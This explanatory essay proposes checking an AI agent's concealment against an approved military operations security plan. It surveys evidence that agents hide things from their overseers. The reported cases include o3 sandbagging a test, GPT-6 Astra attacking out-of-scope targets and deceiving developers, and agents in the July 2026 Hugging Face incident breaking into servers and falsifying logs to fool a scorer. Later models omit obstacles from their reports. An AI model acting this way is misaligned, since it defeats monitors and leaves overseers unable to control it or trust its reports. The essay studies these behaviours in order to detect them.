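# Checking an AI agent's concealment against an approved operations security plan

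## What does an operations security plan approve?

Operations security (OPSEC) is the military process of finding out what an adversary could learn by watching one's own forces, then choosing measures to keep the adversary from learning it. In the United States, the staff writes the result into an OPSEC plan, a short part of the larger plan or order for an operation, and a commander approves it. The plan lists the facts the force wants to protect and the measures it will take to protect them, such as radio silence during a sea crossing.

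An operations security plan records in advance what a force is allowed to hide and by what means. It could therefore serve as a standard for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent working for a military staff may have to hide things as part of its job, and the commander will want to know whether it hid only what the plan called for. Whether this check can work depends first on what the plan contains. The main public account of these plans is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016), the US doctrine for operations involving more than one military service, also known as JP 3-13.3.

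### Where the process comes from and how it runs

Operations security (OPSEC) goes back to PURPLE DRAGON, a study that US forces began in 1966 to find out how the enemy in Vietnam kept learning of American air missions in advance. The investigators examined the missions from the enemy's point of view, looking for routine activities that gave them away. By the usual account, the share of B-52 bomber missions of which the enemy had early warning fell from 34 percent to 5 percent. This is a wartime before-and-after comparison, so it can't show that the study caused the whole drop. The method remained in use, and in 1988 a presidential directive required every executive department and agency that supports national security missions to set up a formal OPSEC program.

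*Critical information* means specific facts about one's own intentions, capabilities and activities that an adversary needs to act effectively. These facts need not be classified. Other security programs guard classified material, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff assign OPSEC to protect the unclassified details that surround an operation and reveal it.

An *indicator* is a visible action or a piece of public information from which an adversary could work out critical information. For example, if crews use a piece of ground equipment only to service strategic bombers, an observer who sees it at a fighter base can conclude that bombers have arrived or soon will, and he will start looking for other signs. Changes are the easiest indicators to spot, because an observer only has to notice a departure from the usual pattern, not understand it. Much of OPSEC therefore consists of carrying on as normal,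 for example by keeping the usual leave policy until an operation starts.

A *measure* is one approved way of hiding or protecting something. US doctrine also calls this a "countermeasure". The Joint Chiefs of Staff mostly use "countermeasure" in their chapters and "measure" in their sample plan.

The process has five steps. Planners first list the critical information, with help from every section of the staff. Next they analyze the threat by asking who the adversary is, what he wants, how he collects intelligence and who might share intelligence with him. They also ask what he already knows, since they can no longer protect that information. In the third step, vulnerability analysis, they search the planned operation for indicators and compare these with the adversary's means of collection. A vulnerability exists only if the adversary can collect the information, interpret it correctly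 and act on it in time.

Most of the choosing happens in the fourth step, risk assessment. Planners propose one or more measures for each vulnerability. The commander and staff then weigh the time and people each measure would require, and how much it would interfere with the operation, against the harm the adversary could do without it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff regard a measure as inappropriate if it would hurt the mission more than the adversary could. Planners also have to consider what new indicators a measure would create. For example, camouflage on a facility that never had any can reveal to an observer that military action is coming. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps' *Operations Security (OPSEC)* (2017) includes worksheets for assigning numerical values to critical information, threats and vulnerabilities and combining them into a risk rating.

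In the fifth step, the command carries out the chosen measures, or writes them into the plan for a future operation. The staff then watches how the adversary reacts to see whether the measures work.

### Which edition is in force

The doctrine might serve as a standard, but it may be out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued it on 6 January 2016 to replace an edition from January 2012. Under the schedule printed at the back, the staff should have completed the next revision by January 2021, five years after signature. As of October 2026, either a newer edition exists or the revision is more than five years late, so it is safest to treat the 2016 wording as the doctrine of that year.

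Documents in this field tend to stay in use for years, so it would not be surprising if some had fallen out of step with others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list in their online library an instruction on joint OPSEC dated 7 May 2012, the same lettered edition referenced in the 2016 publication. The U.S. Marine Corps, in guidance written when the 2012 joint edition was current, cites a Defense Department directive of June 2012 and a department manual of November 2008. In September 2017, the U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps issued a manual to replace one from March 2009. For the current plan layout, the Joint Chiefs of Staff refer readers to a separate manual on planning formats (CJCSM 3130.03), so anyone who built a checker on the 2016 layout would first have to confirm it against that manual.

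### The plan, paragraph by paragraph

In the joint format, the OPSEC plan is Tab C to Appendix 3 (information operations) to Annex C (operations) of the operation plan or order. The U.S. Navy and Marine Corps put it in the same place in their 2017 edition. The plan opens with a list of references, followed by five numbered paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 describes the situation, starting with the enemy. The planner names the likely adversaries and their goals, then describes what they already know about the operation, how they collect intelligence, and how long that intelligence takes to reach their decision-makers. Next, the planner covers the friendly side, listing the operation's major actions and critical information. If the operation has phases, the planner lists the critical information for each one, because a fact that matters early may not need protection later. The paragraph ends with any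 assumptions behind the plan.

Paragraph 2, the mission, only refers back to the main plan.

The measures are in paragraph 3, on execution. After the general concept, the planner is to "identify specific OPSEC measures to be executed by phase, if appropriate" under "Tasks". Each measure goes to a subordinate unit, a supporting command or an agency that has responsibility for it. A long list can go into a separate exhibit. The coordinating instructions then cover measures that involve several units, coordination with the public affairs staff, and termination, meaning when and how the force stops a measure. Termination gets its own line because a successful measure is worth protecting after the operation, since an adversary who learns how it worked can prepare for it next time. The rest of the paragraph covers feedback on whether the measures work, formal OPSEC assessments and reports afterwards.

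Paragraph 4 covers administrative and logistic support. Paragraph 5 covers command, where the planner states who has authority to approve the start and end of execution, which commanders support which, and who oversees the measures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want particular detail on oversight when the unit carrying out a measure comes from outside the chain of command.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to put measures in paragraph 3 even when they protect logistics or communications, which could otherwise easily leave them scattered over paragraphs 4 and 5. A checker should therefore find all the approved measures in one place.

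Real plans are rarely public, so the entries below are invented. They follow the joint format and are written for a force that will cross a stretch of sea and land on a coast.

| Phase | Critical information | Measure | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Date of departure | Keep to normal leave policy until the day before sailing | All units |
| Preparation | Which units are going | Move equipment to the port after dark | Logistics command |
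| Crossing | Position of the ships | Radars off; no radio except distress calls | Each ship |
| Landing | Remaining ammunition | Send resupply requests by encrypted channels only | Logistics command |

By the landing phase, the table no longer lists the ships' position, because the enemy can see the ships from the beach, so no entry covers a radar that is still off. The table also has no column for the adversary, whose identity and methods are in paragraph 1. A reader needs both paragraphs to know whom a measure is meant to hide something from.

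The joint format assigns tasks to units, commands and agencies, and has no category for software. An AI agent would presumably be covered by the entry for the unit that runs it. If a contractor or another agency runs the agent, the format's line on oversight from outside the chain of command seems to apply.

### How specific the measures are

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give planners 28 numbered examples of measures to choose from: nine operational and logistic, eight technical and eleven administrative. Some are much more specific than others.

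Some examples name an act that a bystander could confirm. Aircraft fly low to avoid radar, or approach a target with the sun behind them. Ships go slowly to make less noise and turn off selected equipment, and anyone with a receiver can tell whether a ship's radar is on. Other examples give only the result and leave the means to whoever has the task. Units are to conceal the issuing of orders and budget transactions that would point to preparations, and to move supplies in a way that hides where the combat units are. "Conceal the issuance of orders" could cover a locked drawer, a private channel or a deleted message, so a plan made up of entries like that would be much harder to check against.

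Several examples are things to avoid doing, such as posting a schedule on a notice board. A few, such as striking an adversary's satellites or jamming its radars during hostilities, count as OPSEC measures because they stop the adversary from collecting information, though they are not concealment in any ordinary sense. A check on concealment would therefore use only part of the list of approved measures.

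Planners seldom write a plan from scratch. U.S. Marine Corps guidance includes a sample OPSEC plan and examples of critical information, indicators and countermeasures, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow staffs to draw up generic lists of critical information beforehand. Some of the wording in real plans is probably copied directly from such templates. Such wording is convenient for a program reading many plans, but it may contain little information about the specific operation.

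### Who approves what

The commander approves the plan and selects its measures together with the staff. An OPSEC planner drafts the plan, helps compile the list of critical information and develops the measures. An OPSEC program manager advises the commander and runs the organization's standing program. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each measure needs the appropriate authorities and coordination before OPSEC personnel put it into effect. The commander must also approve leaving a measure out, since that means accepting a risk.

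Coordination matters because hiding too much can do damage even when the information is hidden only from the adversary. A commander may want the enemy to see certain things. If a deception plan depends on the enemy noticing a column of trucks on the coast road, the staff has to make sure that nobody hides the trucks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that OPSEC and deception support each other when staffs coordinate them properly but can otherwise work directly against each other. A well-meaning agent that added concealment on its own initiative could ruin such a plan without knowing it existed.

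OPSEC mainly withholds true information. Two related activities put out false information, and both need approval of their own.

*Cover* uses false assertions to hide the true identity or affiliation of a person or organization, in support of authorized and lawful activities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish it from OPSEC, which withholds information without misrepresenting it. All cover needs an approved cover plan, even when it supports OPSEC.

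*Military deception* means giving an adversary misleading information so that they make a wrong decision. OPSEC planners have no authority to conduct it, but commanders may use it in two situations. The first is to support OPSEC while preparing or carrying out normal operations, provided they coordinate in advance any action that will affect other commanders. The second is when their forces are in combat or under threat of imminent attack.

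Deception in support of OPSEC is hard to classify. It creates many false indicators so that foreign intelligence services have trouble telling what a force is doing, and it does not target any particular decision maker. The command's deception officer takes part in planning or carrying it out. Yet the 2016 edition classes it as an OPSEC countermeasure, and "deception" appears in the same general list of countermeasures as encryption and camouflage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's own list therefore includes an exception to the rule that OPSEC never misrepresents anything. Tab C could contain an entry that involves falsehood, and its inclusion would not show whether the people with authority over deception had agreed to it.

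An agent that writes messages all day can easily cross from withholding information into deception. Suppose the plan protects a sailing date, and the agent has instructions to keep the date out of its emails to suppliers. An email that omits the date carries out an OPSEC measure. Giving a false date would also hide the real one from the suppliers, but it is deception or something close to it, and a plan entry about withholding the date does not authorize it.

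Permission to hide things also comes from outside the plan. The plan covers one operation, while the standing OPSEC program applies whether or not an operation is under way. Under that general policy, staff shred documents, encrypt messages and keep unit news off social media. Separate security programs require still more concealment for classified information. A clerk who shreds a draft is normally following one of these standing rules, and Tab C may not mention shredding at all. A checker would need the standing rules as well as Tab C, because a good deal of ordinary and even compulsory secrecy would look excessive under Tab C alone.

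### A list of tasks or a list of permissions

In computing, an *allowlist* is a list of permitted actions, and the system flags or blocks everything else. Using an OPSEC plan to judge an agent's concealment means treating paragraph 3 as an allowlist, which fits poorly with parts of the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that OPSEC's most important characteristic is its use of a process, and that OPSEC is "not a collection of specific rules and instructions". They offer their 28 examples "as a guide only" because measures have to vary as much as the vulnerabilities they address. They also expect staffs to revise a plan as feedback comes in.

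These remarks count against the idea much less than they seem to, because they are about drawing up a plan. The warning about rules concerns how a staff should think at that stage, when planners may consider any measure, and "as a guide only" describes the menu in the doctrine from which they choose. Neither remark concerns the list that a commander has already approved for a particular operation. The relevant sentence for that list is the one requiring authority before a measure takes effect. OPSEC personnel may therefore carry out only authorized measures, which suggests that the list is closed.

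A harder problem is that the entries in paragraph 3 are tasks units must carry out. The format has no line forbidding measures the planner left off, and no place to record measures that were rejected. If camouflage is missing from the plan, the commander may have rejected it in the risk assessment because it would have alerted the enemy, or it may never have come up. The difference matters when judging an agent that used camouflage, but the plan doesn't show which happened. The staff's working papers from the risk assessment might show it.

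Existing ways of checking OPSEC also look only for too little concealment. To find out whether units are carrying out their measures properly, the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest counting such things as completed training, trash can inspections and the amount of critical information in unencrypted email. More protection always scores better on these counts, so they would not detect a unit that hid too much. OPSEC assessments have a similar bias, because the assessors try to see the operation as an adversary would and so find what leaks out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expressly distinguish these assessments from security inspections, which check whether an organization complies with its directives. A check for excess concealment would be closer to an inspection, with the plan serving as the directive, which would be a new use for the plan.

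The plan also contains little about the agent's own side. A *friendly monitor* is any person, office or program on that side with a right to see what the agent does, such as a commander, an auditor or a logging system. OPSEC already uses friendly monitors. The National Security Agency, for example, runs a joint activity that monitors US military communications for lapses, within legal limits. Paragraph 1 of the plan has a detailed place for the adversaries from whom the force hides things, but no paragraph is set aside for friendly monitors. The closest is the oversight line in paragraph 5. A planner who filled it in carefully would at least name someone who must be able to see each measure at work.

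## What evidence is there that AI agents conceal their actions from the people they work for?

Checking an agent's concealment against an approved plan is only worthwhile if agents sometimes hide things from the people they work for. The evidence that they do all concerns civilian systems, and it comes from laboratory tests, documents that AI companies publish about their models, and a large incident in July 2026.

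A *concealment action* is any action by an agent that makes information harder for someone to see, find or interpret. The definition leaves out intent, which is hard to establish. If an agent's report omits a step that failed, the agent may be hiding the failure, or it may have considered the step unimportant or lost track of it. In each case the report leaves the commander unaware of the failure, but only deliberate hiding suggests that the agent would also obstruct attempts to discover it. Most evidence of intent comes from the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts, which is not always reliable.

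### Laboratory tests

The best-known test of deliberate hiding is Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The researchers counted an action as covert if the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, which excludes honest mistakes, at least in principle. They used 26 tests with more than 180 scenarios in total. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model learned from a document it came across that a model would not be released if it did too well on a chemistry test, and it deliberately answered some questions wrongly.

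Initially, o3 acted covertly in 13 percent of cases and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7 percent. After the researchers trained both models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 percent.

It's not clear how much of that drop would carry over to ordinary work. After the training, the models' written reasoning more often mentioned that they might be in a test. Experiments also showed that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing the test. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates are also a poor guide to current models.

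Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed the model in simulated cybersecurity work to see whether it kept to its assignment. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts. Those developers were outsiders in the simulation, so this is evidence that the model deceived third parties rather than the people it worked for.

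In some runs, the institute had told the model that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, and the model attacked unlisted targets anyway. Sometimes it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits, then justified the action because it seemed harmless or because no instruction expressly forbade it. An OPSEC plan has no place to list forbidden measures, so an agent that reasoned this way could treat many unlisted measures as permitted, even if the plan were meant as an allowlist.

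Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is more reassuring about its own. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 keeps the same rating, and the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. These judgments are about catastrophe, and an agent could leave awkward facts out of its reports to a logistics officer every week without coming near that threshold.

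### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have had no solution.

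On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a message in a shared part of OpenAI's systems, where other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

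The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert from OpenAI's security monitoring exposed them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

Much of this stayed out of sight even though the agents made no effort to hide it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. These events are better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about concealment by agents.

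The agents deliberately tried to conceal how they had obtained their flags. Within hours they had worked out a way to produce any flag without breaking into the program. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained that way, so they looked for ways to change the record. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it examined expressed clear interest in tampering. In at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents successfully falsified recorded actions. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials, and it found no agent that had used them to pass off a cheated flag as legitimate. It couldn't rule out subtler cases, since good enough tampering would leave no trace in the transcript. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check the agents expected.

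In every case METR saw, the agents wrote that they altered the record to mislead the scorer, and they didn't mention misleading people. They also often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks at both companies. Reasoning about deceiving humans was rare and weak. The clearest examples, such as submitting a harmful code change under a harmless description, involved people at Hugging Face or other targets. No agent alerted a human to what was happening, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

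The finding about humans offers a military staff only limited reassurance, because the scorer, though a program, was still a friendly monitor. A staff with many agents and few people to watch them would depend heavily on automated monitors like the one the agents tried to fool in July.

Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. Fortune (2026), four weeks before METR published, described the agents as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and said they might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI also lists looking up solutions as a primary motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60 percent, and solutions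 or other runs were for about 30 percent, but METR did not inspect the classifications closely and considered the two motives hard to separate.

METR's version is more relevant to a check on concealment because an agent that breaks into another company to learn what its scorer looks for is studying its own monitor, rather than stealing answers to cheat at its task. METR also found strong evidence that agents often recognized the behavior as unintended, so the suggestion that they saw nothing wrong with it is no longer well supported.

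The investigation team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read itself, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents were often unreliable and could not rule out that some had misled it. The basic counts are probably sound, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people relies on reviewers with poor judgment and a possible bias toward leniency.

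### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and it showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behavior than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this more mildly, saying that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

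A model's inaccurate report of its own actions could be a lie, an omission or an error, and the press accounts don't distinguish between these or give any rates. OpenAI's decision to delay a product over the problem is good evidence that the company considered it serious, but weak evidence of how often the model deliberately hid anything.

The model's overstepping seems to be tied to its persistence, which users want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain finds it difficult to balance this persistence against keeping an agent within its limits. A military staff would presumably want a persistent agent too. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and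 planned to look for the cause and give the model more training that rewards correct behavior.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work and showed more signs of recognizing tests. The model knew about the obstacles it omitted, but that doesn't establish that it meant to mislead anyone. A model could learn to write cheerful, incomplete summaries because training rewarded them.

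Other results for GPT-6.2 Astra look better. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from Gray Swan, an AI security company, on how often models cheat to raise their scores without doing the assigned task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate in the comparison. The rate was 4.1 percent for two Claude models, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures measure cheating, so a model could score well on them and still leave things out of its reports. Still, the wide spread suggests that no single rate of misbehavior applies to all AI agents.

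### The objection that the tests are contrived

Researchers often test whether a model will hide something by building a scenario in which hiding it is advantageous. They may also switch off the usual safeguards and run the scenario hundreds of times. A rate of 13 percent under those conditions doesn't mean that an agent hides something in 13 percent of its ordinary work. The UK institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and acknowledged that the model's awareness of the simulation may have influenced some of its behavior.

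This objection is right about the rates, but it doesn't show that the true rates are lower. In the 2025 study, awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly, so artificial scenarios could also understate the true rates.

Real incidents provide more direct evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's servers, and nobody at OpenAI had designed the events to test whether agents would falsify their records. Engadget lists other cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

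That reply only partly succeeds. The July agents were still taking a test, with reduced safeguards and tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI says one cause of their behavior was that they had no safe way to give up. In the other cases, agents overstepped their limits on real systems, but there is little detail about whether they hid this from the company. Together, the incidents establish that agents will exceed their instructions outside a staged scenario. There is good evidence that agents deliberately conceal their actions from their own side when the monitor is a program, but only limited evidence that they do so when the monitor is a person.

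Some deception may also be fairly easy to catch. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR report, reports deceptive behavior in about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. These numbers may be inexact because the summary is second-hand, but if the proportions are roughly right, a careful review would have caught most of these deceptions, which is a reason to have someone do one.

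### Agents in military work

US forces already use agents widely, mostly for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes the tool that lets personnel build such agents without programming. The tool is for unclassified tasks, such as summarizing action items and drafting award submissions. Unclassified office work still matters for OPSEC because it can easily contain critical information.

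Some agents are closer to operations, such as those in Agent Network, a project that the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced in June 2026. These agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents do not select or strike targets themselves, and commanders make every decision. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

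MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that a Pentagon team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The team's leader said it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The evidence on planning and logistics is more tentative. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a research testbed in which soldiers plan operations with AI agents. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has studied how AI decision support could help with ammunition resupply, but only as a proposal.

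MeriTalk also reports a warning that applies to all of these uses. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described a hypothetical AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records, each properly protected, and works out which units will struggle over the next 60 days. No single source would contain that assessment, so in OPSEC terms the system would have produced new critical information, possibly after the staff had finished listing what to protect.

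No public case shows a military AI agent hiding something from its own side. These accounts also don't describe an agent assigned to carry out an OPSEC measure. The absence of cases doesn't prove much, because the programs are new, most public accounts come from the officials running them, and the armed forces would have good reason to classify such a failure.

The case for a check therefore rests on an analogy between military and civilian agents. The analogy is somewhat persuasive because the military buys AI from the same companies that supply civilians. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini. However, the versions on the portal may differ from the ones researchers tested, and the Pentagon may configure them differently.

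The analogy is weakest on whether the agents had orders to conceal anything. In the July incident they had none, so a falsified record was suspicious as soon as someone noticed it. An agent working under an OPSEC plan would have orders to conceal some things, so concealment alone would prove nothing. None of the tests or incidents described above shows whether permission to hide things from an adversary makes an agent more likely to hide things from its commander.

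## How would actions be checked against the plan, step by step?

When an agent has orders to hide some things, a checker would have to compare each of its concealment actions with what the commander approved. Before the operation, staff would turn each measure in the plan into a record with fixed fields. While the agent works, the checker would find the concealment actions in its log, match them against the records and return a verdict on each action.

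This procedure is a proposal, since there seems to be no public account of a checker like this in military use. Most of its parts already exist in civilian computing, and some have test results.

### Turning measures into records

Each record has six fields:

1. Kind of action: what the measure allows, such as encrypting a message or switching off a radio.
2. Information protected: the facts that the action may hide.
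3. Kept from: the people and programs that the measure is meant to keep from seeing those facts.
4. Who may do it: the units, offices or agents with permission to carry it out.
5. Period: when the permission starts and ends.
6. Conditions: anything else the commander requires, such as a method to use or someone to inform.

Paragraphs 1 and 3 of the joint plan format contain most of the information needed for this check. Conditions on a measure may appear in the coordinating instructions, but some may be unwritten and known only to the staff who chose the measure.

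The "kept from" field does not come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's sample plan, which has no place to state, for each measure, whom a unit may keep information from.

The planner has to specify separately for each measure whom it hides information from. A default that covered only the adversaries in paragraph 1 would be too narrow, because OPSEC often keeps information from the force's own people as well. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against posting loading schedules where personnel without a need to know can read them. Encryption shuts out everyone who lacks the key, including people the planner never thought about. It would help to list the friendly monitors once for the whole plan and assume that they may see everything unless a record expressly names them. Otherwise a phrase such as "anyone without a need to know" could be read to include the auditor.

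A language model could draft the records, but a person would need to check them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, covers the use of models to translate ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations kept the original meaning. Newer models may do better, and a six-field record is much simpler than PDDL.

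In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write safety rules for an agent that controls a robotic arm. When the rules flagged an action as dangerous, they were right 95.56 percent of the time, but they caught only 70.96 percent of the dangerous actions. These rules forbid actions, whereas OPSEC records permit them, so mistakes in the records would have the opposite effect. A missing record would cause false alarms, and an overly broad one would let unapproved concealment through.

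Checking the drafts by hand seems manageable. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a model to draft formal rules from policy documents, then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. They still found rules to correct and add when they audited their results. An OPSEC plan with a dozen measures should take less time, but its authors would have to find any mistakes in the rules before the operation.

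### Finding and matching the actions

The agent's log lists its tool calls, such as messages sent, files changed and settings altered. The checker first has to decide which of these hid something. Some tools hide things almost by definition, including those that encrypt, delete, restrict access or switch off a transmitter, so the checker can examine every use of them. Other actions hide something only in some circumstances. Leaving someone off a distribution list is concealment only if that person would normally get the message, so the checker needs to know who normally gets which messages.

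For each concealment action, the checker then fills in the same six fields as in the records: what the agent did, what information this hid, who could no longer see it, which unit the agent was working for, when it happened, and under what conditions. This assumes the log is complete and accurate, which a staff can't take for granted.

The checker should get these facts from the systems involved rather than from the agent's explanation, which might be misleading. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a similar precaution with an airline booking agent. In one task, a customer gave the agent false information to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. The agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs when a separate program looked up the booking before allowing a cancellation, and in at most one run out of 16 without the program.

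An action passes only if a single measure in the plan matches it on every field and names everyone the action prevents from seeing the information.

All six matches must come from the same record. Otherwise, a checker could combine the kind of action in one measure with the longer period in another and find a permission that nobody gave. If a single message hides two facts that come under different measures, the checker should judge it as two separate actions.

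An action passes the part of the rule about people only if the measure names every person and program that loses sight of the information. For example, if the measure names only the enemy, an action that hides a request from both the enemy and an auditor fails.

If an action fails, the verdict depends on which field doesn't match:

- *Unlisted concealment* matches no measure in the plan. Usually no record contains that kind of action, or none allows it for that information. An action is also unlisted if the wrong unit carries it out, if it ignores a condition, or if it hides something from an outsider the measure doesn't name.
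- *Redirected concealment* is of an approved kind but fails on the "kept from" field, because it hides something from a friendly monitor instead of, or as well as, the adversary.
- *Expired concealment* fails on the period, because it continues or takes place after the permission has ended.

If an action fails on several fields, the checker should report all of the failures, starting with any case where a friendly monitor lost sight of something. The verdicts don't depend on the agent's intent, so an agent could receive any of them after misreading the plan or after improvising in a way the commander would have welcomed.

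### A river crossing

Suppose a brigade will start crossing a river at 04:00 on 12 May. An agent in its logistics section orders supplies, schedules convoys and controls the radio settings of the lead battalion. The plan names the brigade commander, the movement control office and the brigade's auditor as friendly monitors. Its four measures all resemble examples in the joint doctrine.

| Kind of action | Information protected | Kept from | Who may do it | Period | Conditions |
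|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt supply messages | Quantities, routes and destinations | The enemy; anyone outside the supply network | All units | Until the operation ends | Use the brigade's own keys |
| Keep supply requests off the unclassified system | What the brigade is asking for | The enemy; users of that system with no role in supply | Logistics section | Until 04:00 on 12 May | File the request on the classified system |
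| Keep the lead battalion's radios silent | Its position and readiness | The enemy | Lead battalion; logistics section | 16:00 on 11 May to 04:00 on 12 May | Report to headquarters by telephone or courier |
| Vary convoy times | The pattern of deliveries | The enemy | Logistics section | Until 04:00 on 12 May | Move by two hours at most; tell movement control |

Some conditions prevent a measure from hiding too much. Radio silence would also stop the brigade commander from hearing his lead battalion, so the battalion has to report by telephone or courier. The two-hour limit on convoys instead keeps the change in deliveries small. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list changes in normal delivery patterns among the typical signs of a coming operation, so a large change could attract the attention that the measure is meant to avoid.

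The agent's log contains six concealment actions.

| Action | Field that fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts a fuel order | None | Passes |
| Moves a convoy from 22:00 to 23:15 | None | Passes |
| Keeps a request off the unclassified system, and withholds it from the auditor | Kept from | Redirected |
| Deletes a routing log | Kind of action; kept from | Unlisted, and hides something from the auditor |
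| Sends messages about convoys that don't exist | Kind of action | Unlisted |
| Keeps the lead battalion's radios off at 04:30 on 12 May | Period | Expired |

The encrypted fuel order passes the check because the agent used the brigade's own keys, so the auditor can still read it. It would have failed if only the agent had held the key. The convoy change passes because the agent shifted the timing by only 75 minutes and told movement control.

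The withheld request is the easiest to miss. The agent needs bridging equipment, and an observer who saw it arrive could learn a great deal about a river crossing. The agent correctly keeps the request off the unclassified system and files it on the classified one, but then removes the auditor from the list of people who can open it. Five of the six fields match, and the enemy learns nothing. A checker that looked only at the kind of action would miss the auditor's removal.

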